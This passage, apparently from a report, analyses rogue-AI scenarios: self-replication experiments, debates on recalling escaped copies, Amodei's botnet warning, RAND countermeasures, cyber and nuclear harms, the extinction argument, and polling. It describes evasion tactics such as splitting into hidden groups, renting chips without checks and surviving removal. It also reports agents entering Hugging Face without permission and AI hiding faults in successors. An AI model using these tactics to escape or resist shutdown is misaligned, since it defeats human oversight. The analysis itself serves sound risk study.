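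An AI running on hijacked hardware would not have to pay rent, but to spread it would have to find new machines faster than it lost old ones. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, describes the Toronto worm as "persistent" and "self-sufficient" because it used the chips of computers it had broken into. That description fits only the smaller of the team's trials, because the researchers supplied the chips in the main runs.

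### Whether anyone could recall a replicator

Segerie's larger claim is that an AI able to support itself and adapt would be past the "point of no return". He assumed that its weights were public, either released by the developer or leaked. People would have shared them too widely for anyone to delete every copy. Switching off the internet would stop the food deliveries that cities depend on. Even restarting every cloud company's machines would not be enough, because a copy could lie dormant on a private computer, or a person could start the AI again.

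Segerie also expected removal attempts to act like natural selection. The copies that hid or resisted best would survive and multiply, so later generations would be harder to remove and might care more about surviving. He put the chance that this would lead to a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60 per cent. He thought early versions would probably be "very dumb" and possible to stop, and he did not expect the first capable ones to kill everyone.

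The 60 per cent figure is of limited use because it applies only to an AI that can already hide successfully and resist shutdown, and whether an AI could do those things is most of what needs to be shown. The selection argument also requires copies to differ in ways that they pass on, but exact copies all have the same weights. They could still pass on notes and software. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, later copies did better with notes that earlier ones had left, but they inherited know-how rather than a stronger drive to survive.

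Richard Ngo, the essay's leading critic, thought such an AI would live "at the fringes of human society". It would have to fight off constant attempts to detect and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would have to improve itself as fast as the leading laboratories improved their models, with far less computing power. Once it spent large sums, it would also have to fool the police and everyone it dealt with.

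Ngo accepted that a superintelligence could do all this and that the result would be terrible. For AIs near or slightly above human level, he was more worried about the millions of copies that people would be running deliberately, some of them on very sensitive work such as developing the next generation of AI. Those copies would already have hardware and access and would not need to hide.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that escaped AIs could matter most if the world tried to slow AI development down. Laboratories would then improve their models more slowly, so an escaped AI could keep up more easily. He guessed that quite powerful AIs at large would make a serious slowdown about 20 per cent less likely to work. He added that these AIs would have more skilled labour than any human organisation has ever had.

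Ngo answered that a world able to agree on a major slowdown could probably also severely restrict escaped AIs, and that a larger workforce would be easier to detect. He thought it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power. Greenblatt doubted that, and another participant reported renting 24 data-centre chips the previous week without any identity check.

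In a further reply, one writer made the narrower claim that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if governments made a concerted effort. Large numbers of untracked chips are spread around the world, and an AI with money could pay people to obtain and install them. It could also divide itself into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, so that finding one would not expose the rest. The writer noted that hacker networks and insurgencies have been very hard to eliminate, but did not claim that such AIs would control even 5 per cent of the world's chips or could do significant damage with them.

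Dividing into groups would be expensive for a large model. The same writer roughly estimates that a model with about 10 trillion parameters would need 20 servers with eight chips each, and that ordinary data-centre connections between them would be barely fast enough. Each group would cost $400 to $640 an hour, at $2.50 to $4 per chip. Police would also have 20 servers to look for instead of one. Small models would suit this strategy far better, but they would be less able to outwit investigators.

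Much of this disagreement is about how much it would matter if some copies survived. Segerie argues, as does the narrower reply, that people might never remove the last copy, while Ngo argues that the remaining copies would be weak. Both claims could be true, and the surviving copies would then resemble the "roaches of the internet" that the HACCA team described.

Later events give each side some support. Open-weight models have become much better at hacking since 2024, which makes Segerie's starting point more realistic. But no published case shows an AI funding itself for an extended period while people tried to stop it. The most serious incidents of 2026 involved agents on their developers' own machines, where computing power was plentiful, which is closer to what Ngo feared.

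### Amodei's warning about the whole internet

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he feared a swarm of agents might be able, within 6 to 12 months, to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

He reasoned from the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents had done little economic harm. He believed that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He also thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

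Amodei worried that a swarm could do this but did not predict that one would. The period he named ends between March and September 2027, so nobody can yet say he was wrong. He does not explain in his essay how the swarm would find hardware, spread between different kinds of machine or survive attempts to remove it.

The warning was part of an argument for slowing down. Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree limits on the pace of progress, followed by an attempt at a global agreement. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours that the industry should control its pace and promised evaluators the same access. The post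 Franzen quotes does not mention a botnet, so it is not evidence that Altman shares the forecast.

Many security professionals rejected the forecast. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that its proponents do not show how it would get from concept to reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, thought taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

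Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made a more specific objection. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and computing power. If the swarm uses a company's model, the company can monitor it and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, somebody has to supply the computing power. Lee called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". It limits large models more than small ones, and hijacked chips would ease it, though the AI would still have to keep finding them.

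Other security professionals Sabin interviewed took the danger more seriously, but their claims were weaker than Amodei's because they did not require the whole internet to fall. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel believed that persistent swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage, because they would only need to compromise a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

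The variety of systems on the internet offers some protection, but less than the number of separate networks suggests, because many of them rely on the same software. In 2024, according to Ortutay, one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Popular applications create similar weak points. Sabin reports that researchers at the company Calif used AI to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. People directed that work, so it suggests how fast a worm might spread through one service but doesn't show what an AI would do without instructions.

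The scale in Amodei's warning is harder to defend than the timetable. A botnet that started with 1,000 machines would reach 10 billion after about 23 doublings, which would take about 70 days if it doubled every three days. But it could keep doubling only while it kept finding machines it could break into, and no known weakness affects every phone, server, router and television. The Kimwolf botnet's 2 million devices are 0.02 per cent of 10 billion.

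John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist who objected that powerful models need data centres, told Ortutay that the fear would seem more realistic if there were evidence that these models could replicate on other systems. Palisade had published such evidence for small models four months earlier. In Anthropic's study, which followed in October, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, according to The Korea Times, though on a simplified test network that lacked some security measures. GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model instead of a copy of itself, so its success does not show that a large model can move its own weights.

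The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea of a rogue AI taking over the entire internet by September 2027. A lasting botnet of small AI models on poorly protected machines is much more plausible. Ortutay reports that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to repair their software and build defences. Defenders there might remove almost no copies each day, so some copies could survive after well-defended companies had removed theirs.

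### Countermeasures and their costs

Defenders can slow an escaped AI's copying or remove its copies faster. The most useful measures do this without damaging other systems on the network. Few of these measures have been tested against an AI that was trying to survive.

| Measure | Effect on the growth model | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model weights | Prevents the first outside copy of a closed model | Does nothing about open-weight models |
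| Find and repair software flaws faster | Lengthens the doubling time | Small organisations lack the staff |
| Check the identity of people who rent chips or move money | Lengthens the doubling time | Burdens honest customers, and fails if some countries don't take part |
| Share warnings and set decoys for AI agents | Raises the share removed | Victims have to disclose attacks quickly |
| Close accounts or cut power to a data centre | Raises the share removed | Interrupts other customers, and requires knowing where the AI is |

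A built-in kill switch takes fewer resources than any of these, but the developer has to install it before the escape, as Shoch and Hupp did with their worms. A capable AI might also find the switch and remove it.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines which options would remain if ordinary measures failed. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. It considers only actions with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

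The most destructive option for shutting down an escaped AI is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics it runs on. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

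Even then, the pulse might not disable the AI. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres often have good shielding of this kind. Power grids are more exposed, so people might lose electricity while the AI's hardware survived. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would avoid the nuclear risk but not the harm to society, because finance, emergency services and industrial controls all depend on it. Vermeer examines three ways of doing it:

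- Persuade or force the largest network companies to stop directing traffic. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- Shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored records would keep many sites reachable for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
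- Disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The world has more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned undersea cables, however, as well as satellites and private connections.

Shutting down the internet would at best keep the AI from spreading and stop its copies from coordinating. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

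The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would search for the AI's copies and delete them. This second kind would have an important advantage, because governments could run it in large data centres while the rogue AI would have to use whatever hardware it could find. But a program restricted enough to stay under control might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and one with fewer restrictions might become a second rogue AI.

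Vermeer judges that such programs are more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative, and concludes that no existing global tool is likely to be reliable. The study is preliminary, and its pessimistic conclusion applies to an extreme case. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which Vermeer says would probably be better whenever people could identify the targets. Identifying them would often be possible if the model needed dozens of data-centre chips in one place, but much harder if it were small and scattered across household devices. However, a small model would also be less likely to pose a threat that justified these measures.

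Countries could have more options if they agreed in advance on what to do, because they could then act locally and quickly instead of relying on one drastic step. They would also need to identify who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which this emerged as one of the main needs of participants, who acted as senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the real attack on Hugging Face, the company locked the agents out a week before anyone established whose they were.

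## How an escape could lead to serious harm

In the fifth step of the rogue AI scenario, an AI that has escaped and survived does serious harm. At that point it would control only computers and whatever people had connected to them. The harms people fear range from a week of costly disruption for businesses to the end of humanity, and the worst would require much more than network access.

| Scale of harm | Rough threshold | What an AI would need beyond network access |
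|---|---|---|
| Costly disruption | Billions of dollars in losses, few deaths | A way to damage many organisations at once, and a reason to do it |
| Mass-casualty disaster | Thousands of deaths | A way to turn computer commands into physical harm, either directly or through how people react |
| Permanent loss of human control, or extinction | People can never recover | The ability to defeat organised resistance everywhere, and to keep its hardware running without human help |

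### Costly disruption

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Ortutay reports that it also knocked out some financial companies, news outlets and government offices. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

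NotPetya, a worm that Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in June 2017, cost more, with total damage commonly estimated at $10 billion. It permanently destroyed data and spread to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft.

Neither program was intelligent, so disruption on this scale does not require a superintelligence. An AI would need a way into many organisations, or into one supplier that many rely on. It would also need a reason to break things, which the agents of 2026 seem to have lacked. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the incidents so far have not caused significant damage.

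Worms like NotPetya depend on rare flaws in very widely used software. The HACCA team, which studied highly autonomous hacking agents, thinks a capable AI could do without such a flaw by patiently gaining access to many organisations before damaging any of them. It might also concentrate on one part of the economy. Lloyd's, the insurance market, modelled a hypothetical major attack on financial payments and estimated that it would cost the United States about $1.1 trillion over five years, roughly 110 times the damage from NotPetya. No real cyberattack has come close to that figure.

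### A test on a well-defended network

Most of these attacks would begin with breaking into company networks. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models could do this without human help on the hardest simulated network it had built (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security firm over five months. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In its earlier networks, AISI's staff had deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had no such route, so the models had to find their own.

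| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this one network. A model that solved it only 78 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of such a streak (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Both Astra models also formed and tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its networks before.

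The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network.

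Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models faced fewer obstacles but also had fewer ways to break in. AISI treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do, because a model that passes a test may be capable of more than the test requires.

The test's most important limitation for judging a rogue AI is that it had no defenders, so it cannot show whether a model would stay hidden, keep its access or do real damage while people tried to remove it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders for this reason. Switching off the safeguards matters less for judging a rogue AI than for predicting what ordinary customers can do, because some safeguards are separate filters that a developer runs alongside its model, and these would not be copied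 with the weights if the model escaped.

The result therefore makes the break-in stage of a disruptive attack much more believable. It provides little evidence about whether an AI could turn thousands of break-ins into damage on the scale of NotPetya before defenders reacted.

### Attacks on power and water

The HACCA paper argues that software could interrupt power or water supplies, but that causing permanent destruction or casualties would be far harder.

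Many industrial sites have mechanical safety devices that no computer controls. A pressure relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands the software sends. If these devices cover every dangerous failure, no hacker can make the plant explode. An attacker would also need detailed engineering knowledge and probably real equipment to practise on. In one attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, the intruders got into the safety system but twice shut the plant down by accident, which led staff to discover them.

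Cyberattacks by governments have also caused little physical destruction. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's several thousand centrifuges, which delayed the country's nuclear programme but didn't stop it. Russia launched an unprecedented number of cyberattacks against Ukraine in 2022, but its missiles and other conventional weapons did far more damage. These state hackers were skilled and had months to prepare, so an AI of similar skill would probably struggle to cause much physical destruction too.

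Power and water outages can kill people. Hospitals, dialysis patients and people in extreme cold depend on electricity, and specialist engineers may need weeks to restore industrial systems one at a time. But deaths would depend on how long the outage lasted and how well people coped. Engineers can run some equipment by hand, and governments can bring in generators and drinking water. An AI would have to keep services down in many places at once, despite those efforts, to cause a disaster through power or water outages alone.

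Ships and aircraft are more exposed because a moving vehicle cannot always fail safely. In 2024 a cargo ship lost power and hit a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people and causing damage that will cost $4 billion to $5 billion to repair. This was an accident, not a cyberattack, but it shows that a technical failure can cause billions of dollars in physical damage without killing thousands of people.

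AI models have made progress on simulated industrial systems. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an AISI exercise involving such a system in three of ten tries, which no earlier model had done. A simulation cannot show whether the mechanical devices at a real plant would have prevented any harm.

### Accidental nuclear escalation

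In the HACCA team's most detailed scenario for mass death, an AI damages or enters a military system, and a government mistakes the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Human decisions then lead to the deaths, without the AI launching a nuclear weapon or even wanting a war.

The mistake is possible because some satellites and networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The scenario unfolds roughly as follows:

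1. A government sends an autonomous agent to disrupt an enemy's conventional forces during a crisis.
2. The agent spreads further than intended, or enters a system that also supports nuclear forces.
3. The enemy notices and fears that someone is trying to disable its nuclear weapons before a first strike.
4. Its leaders believe they must use those weapons soon or lose them, and they have too little time to find out what happened.

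The critical factor is how much time leaders have to respond. A Russian long-range missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, during which American leaders would have to detect it, judge its purpose and decide whether to respond. A cyberattack on banks or hospitals would usually leave days for diplomacy. The team therefore considers attacks on civilian systems much less likely to end in nuclear war, even if they do more economic damage.

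Autonomous agents could raise the risk by making attacks on military systems cheaper and so more frequent, which would create more chances for one to go wrong. Their mistakes would also be harder to predict than those of ordinary attack software.

A rogue agent could take the place of the government's agent in this story. It might know less than a government about which systems to avoid, and would have less reason to avoid them. The victim might also blame a rival state. An agent that a military built to damage a particular enemy could keep pursuing that aim after escaping, although the team considers this a remote possibility.

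The full sequence seems unlikely. Decades of cyberattacks between rival states have rarely caused serious escalation, and no government treated NotPetya as grounds for war. Senior American officials have judged the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems "fairly minimal", partly because the old equipment has few connections to other networks. But modernisation is adding connections, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Kremlin indicated that a crisis hotline with Washington was not in use.

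This scenario requires far less of an AI than most others that end in mass death. The AI would need only access to the wrong system at the wrong moment, not robots, weapons or a hostile aim. But the scenario also depends on many outside conditions, including an existing crisis, connected systems and leaders who misread what they see.

### The argument for extinction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that AI would kill everyone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky devised the AI-box role-play. Their claim applies to any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Lawfare).

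The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three premises that the book defends at length and two that it mostly assumes. In logical order, they are:

1. Nobody can soon build a superintelligence that lacks long-term goals of its own. (Assumed)
2. Its goals would almost surely lead it to destroy humanity as a side effect. (Defended)
3. It would be able to do so. (Defended)
4. All existing plans to prevent this would fail. (Defended)
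5. Waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. (Assumed)

The premise about waiting supports the book's call for a worldwide ban, while the other four support its prediction that everyone would die. If each of those four has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true and everyone dies is about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent. Neither figure accounts for the chance that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. *Book Review*, which is sympathetic, accepts nearly the whole argument but concludes only that everyone would probably die.

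One premise of the takeover argument is that AI systems will have long-term goals. A system that only answered questions might have no reason to take over anything. Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable system will also be persistent. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes one of their examples, in which OpenAI's o1 model was given a hacking exercise whose target server was not running. The model found a way to start the server and finished the task. This is good evidence that a model can persist within a task, but not that it has goals that outlast the task. *The Argument* considers the premise about long-term goals the main point of intelligent disagreement, since many people expect AI companies to build a much better chatbot rather than a new kind of agent. The companies' heavy investment in agents makes that outcome less likely but does not rule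 it out.

**Destructive aims.** Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured humans who sought out energy-rich food. People ended up liking sweetness rather than energy itself, and later invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Similarly, an AI that picked up an unintended aim in training might satisfy it, once it had more power, in a way that left no room for people. It could do this without hating anyone, just as people destroy the forests where orangutans live without wishing the orangutans harm.

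The comparison with evolution makes unintended aims plausible, but it does not show that almost all of them would be fatal or that developers could never correct them. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect their results and try again. A review in The Argument points out that AI models already behave predictably on wide classes of questions, and the reviewer was as unsure about this premise after reading the book as before.

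A superintelligence could start by paying, persuading or blackmailing people to act for it, then take control of important infrastructure and eventually of robots. As evidence that an AI can raise money, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a language model whose X account posted a request for money to rent a server. Its audience's donations grew into more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. Their book also tells a fictional story in which an AI creates a disease that only it can help people treat.

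Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how an AI would actually win. They compare it to Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human even though nobody can predict its moves. The comparison is persuasive if the AI's advantage is large enough. But chess gives both sides the same pieces, and Stockfish would lose to a competent player if it started with only a king and a pawn. An escaped AI would start with little hardware and no legal rights, against opponents who own nearly everything.

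A rogue AI would also need people for some time, because they run the power stations and make the computer chips it depends on. If it was trying to survive, it would have to automate much of the world's industry before killing everyone. That would take time, and people might notice.

Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers could not monitor and correct an AI system much cleverer than they are. The Argument's review of their book agrees that plans to trap a true superintelligence resemble five-year-olds' plans to trick their parents. But it doubts that a company could reach superintelligence overnight, and calls that claim the weakest part of the book. If progress is more gradual, researchers can learn from weaker systems before they face a stronger one.

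Some critics reject the book's style of reasoning altogether. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on parables and analogies and for not laying out its premises clearly. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. This second objection is strongest against the premise about power. If "superintelligent" means able to achieve almost anything, then a superintelligence could by definition defeat humanity, but it becomes less obvious that anyone can build one.

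### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a broader alternative in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will change the world over decades and under human control, as electricity and the internet did. Their main objection to the superintelligence argument is that it treats intelligence as one thing. They divide it into capability, which is roughly what a system can do when someone lets it try, and power, which is how much it can change in the world (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

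An AI might design better financial strategies than any banker and still be unable to move a dollar without someone's permission. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the step from having capability to gaining power, while people who fear superintelligence tend to treat it as nearly automatic. If it is not automatic, laws, company rules and incentives can limit how much power AI systems get. Narayanan predicts in a presentation that most human work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

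Narayanan and Kapoor also reject "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could improve too suddenly for institutions to adapt. This challenges the premise that every plan would fail, because gradual progress would leave time to correct mistakes.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that they move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is a normal technology". A technology can spread slowly at first and still become unlike anything before it. dkalish adds that the profit motive and competition between the United States and China may push AI past the obstacles that usually slow a new technology.

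The events of 2026 gave both sides some support. Nobody granted OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face, but they were able to get in, which gave them power that their operators had ruled out. This is a problem for any view that relies on people deciding how much power to hand over. However, the agents' power was limited to computers, and Hugging Face took it back within days, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect institutions to do.

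*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes a different criticism. It argues that talk of extinction mainly distracts people from the growing concentration of data and computing power in a few companies. That may be a good reason to pay more attention to this concentration, but it does not make any of the book's premises false. The concentration would also make an AI that gained control of a few dominant companies more dangerous.

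### Harm without an escape

An AI that people trust with important work already has much of what an escaped AI would have to steal. The Argument points out that companies want "AI employees" that can act as independently as human ones, and many people already run AI-written code without checking it. The most serious harms may therefore not require a break-out or copied weights.

An AI used in AI research could hide faults in the successors it helps to build and test, or pass its own aims on to them. The work would look normal to staff, who might then trust later models more than they should. An AI with legitimate access to a laboratory could also speed up dangerous biological work, either because a malicious user asked it to or by mistake.

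**Weapons.** An AI that recommends targets or warns of incoming missiles could cause deaths by making a single confident error. It would not need to control the weapon if officers were used to accepting its advice. The nuclear scenario could also begin with a false warning instead of an intrusion.

Governments and companies could hand over one administrative decision after another to AI systems because the systems made them faster and more cheaply. People would keep the formal right to overrule the systems but might lose the knowledge or time to do so. They could then permanently lose control without any event that looked like an attack.

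These cases weaken the common reassurance that an AI is safe as long as it stays on its developer's machines. The developer could still switch it off, but might hesitate to lose a system that people depended on. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises in 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The exercises suggested that monitoring and emergency plans lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. Such exercises test how well people are prepared, so they are not evidence that an AI would misuse its position.

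Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is useful even to people who reject their optimism. If a capable AI is dangerous because of the power it has, each decision to give a system access to a laboratory, an arsenal or a government department matters as much as the strength of its sandbox. A company can prevent some of the harm by requiring a person to approve irreversible actions.

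### How the evidence thins

The losses from the CrowdStrike outage and the NotPetya attack show how costly disruption across many networks can be. AISI's test shows that an AI can do part of the work an attacker would need to do. But there is no known case of an AI trying, unprompted, to cause damage on that scale.

Most of the evidence about mass-casualty disasters comes from attacks by humans, and much of it is reassuring. States have found it hard to do great physical damage with cyberattacks, and those attacks have not led to nuclear war. These precedents would become less reliable if AI agents made attacks far more frequent or behaved in ways their operators did not understand.

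There is almost no direct evidence about whether rogue AI could cause human extinction, and the arguments concern a kind of system that does not yet exist. Experiments on current models provide evidence on individual premises of those arguments, such as whether training can produce unintended aims, and people on both sides fill the remaining gaps with analogies. The lack of direct evidence is partly unavoidable, because nobody could observe human extinction and then revise their estimate.

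When there is little evidence about a risk, its probability is hard to estimate, but it isn't necessarily small. One careful person might put the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten and another at one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, even the lower figure means an average of 80,000 deaths. That is enough to justify research and inexpensive precautions, but not, on its own, a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

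## Where public worry and expert concern agree and differ

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity, and many AI researchers think there is a real chance of it. But the two groups may have different dangers in mind, since pollsters seldom ask about an AI that spreads through computer networks against its operators' wishes. Someone who calls AI dangerous may be thinking of lost jobs, faked videos or criminals using chatbots.

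### Three polls about extinction

In the autumn of 2026, three polls asked American adults about AI and human survival, with very different results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity and 17 per cent were "almost certain". ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that only 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction in its poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos.

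Sampling error can't explain gaps this large. The last poll covered 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October and had a margin of error of two percentage points, according to News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). The gaps more likely arise because the questions set different thresholds. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent might reasonably feel concerned, call the chance moderate, and still not call the risk high.

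None of these questions measures belief in network escape. Another question in the ABC poll came closer, with 73 per cent seeing a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. But a person could direct the AI to do this, and breaking into a system is different from escaping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That describes a rogue AI, but it would also cover a weapon that attacks the wrong target and never copies itself anywhere.

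When Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Most of the HACCA report on autonomous hacking agents also gives priority to misuse.

Some polls, such as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), don't cover loss of control, so they can't show how many people fear a rogue AI. The Annenberg poll covers 13 areas that AI might affect, from household bills to children's safety online.

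Poll results can also depend on the answers offered. In a June 2026 poll of voters by the policy group AIPI, support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when people could choose standards instead (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). In the same poll, concern rose with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those 65 and over. ABC News reports nearly the opposite pattern, with 65 per cent of people under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those 40 and over. The AIPI figures measure concern among voters, while the ABC News figures measure whether adults think AI is good or bad, so they don't settle which generation is more afraid.

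### Opinion before and after the July attack

Polls don't clearly show that the attack on Hugging Face made people much more worried. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In late September, 64 per cent told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that it was developing too fast, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

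Even this comparison is unreliable, because Pew recorded 16 per cent as "not sure", while almost everyone in the later poll of 2,140 adults chose one of three speeds. Leaving out the unsure raises the February figure to 75 per cent, and worry then appears to have fallen. Quinnipiac's evidence is better because it had also polled on the same subject in March. In both months, slightly more than half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The summer's events may still have changed what people had in mind when they said they were worried, but neither question would show this.

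### What experts expect

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It reports Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The team found the US-based experts through the programmes of 21 AI conferences.

| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
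| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | About 60% | 56% |

The experts were much more hopeful overall but no less worried about some specific faults. Experience with AI may explain part of the gap in hopefulness. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer poll, 29 per cent of people who used AI heavily expected its effect on the country to be good, and 29 per cent expected it to be bad. Among those who had not used it in the past month, 9 per cent expected a good effect and 54 per cent a bad one. Using AI may make people more hopeful, or hopeful people may use it more.

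The main findings from Pew's comparison do not cover escape or extinction. The usual reference on extinction is still a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. One of its questions, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was about the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from 1,321 AI researchers was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

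A mean so far above the median shows that a minority gave very high answers. For example, if 80 per cent of researchers had answered 5 per cent and the other 20 per cent had answered 61 per cent, the median would be 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Neither figure alone shows how much the researchers disagreed.

Wording affects experts too. Grace and colleagues asked other researchers in the same survey how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent, higher than for the broader question, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Different people answered the two questions, but mentioning a specific cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

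The results depend even more on who answers. Organisers of a Harvard event on AI and existential risk put a similar question to the audience beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the question and answer format also differed slightly from the 2023 survey's.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the 2023 question. Almost all of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause. This is weak evidence about the danger, because language models learn from human writing and developers then shape the opinions they express. A story that people often tell will appear in the answers whether or not it is likely.

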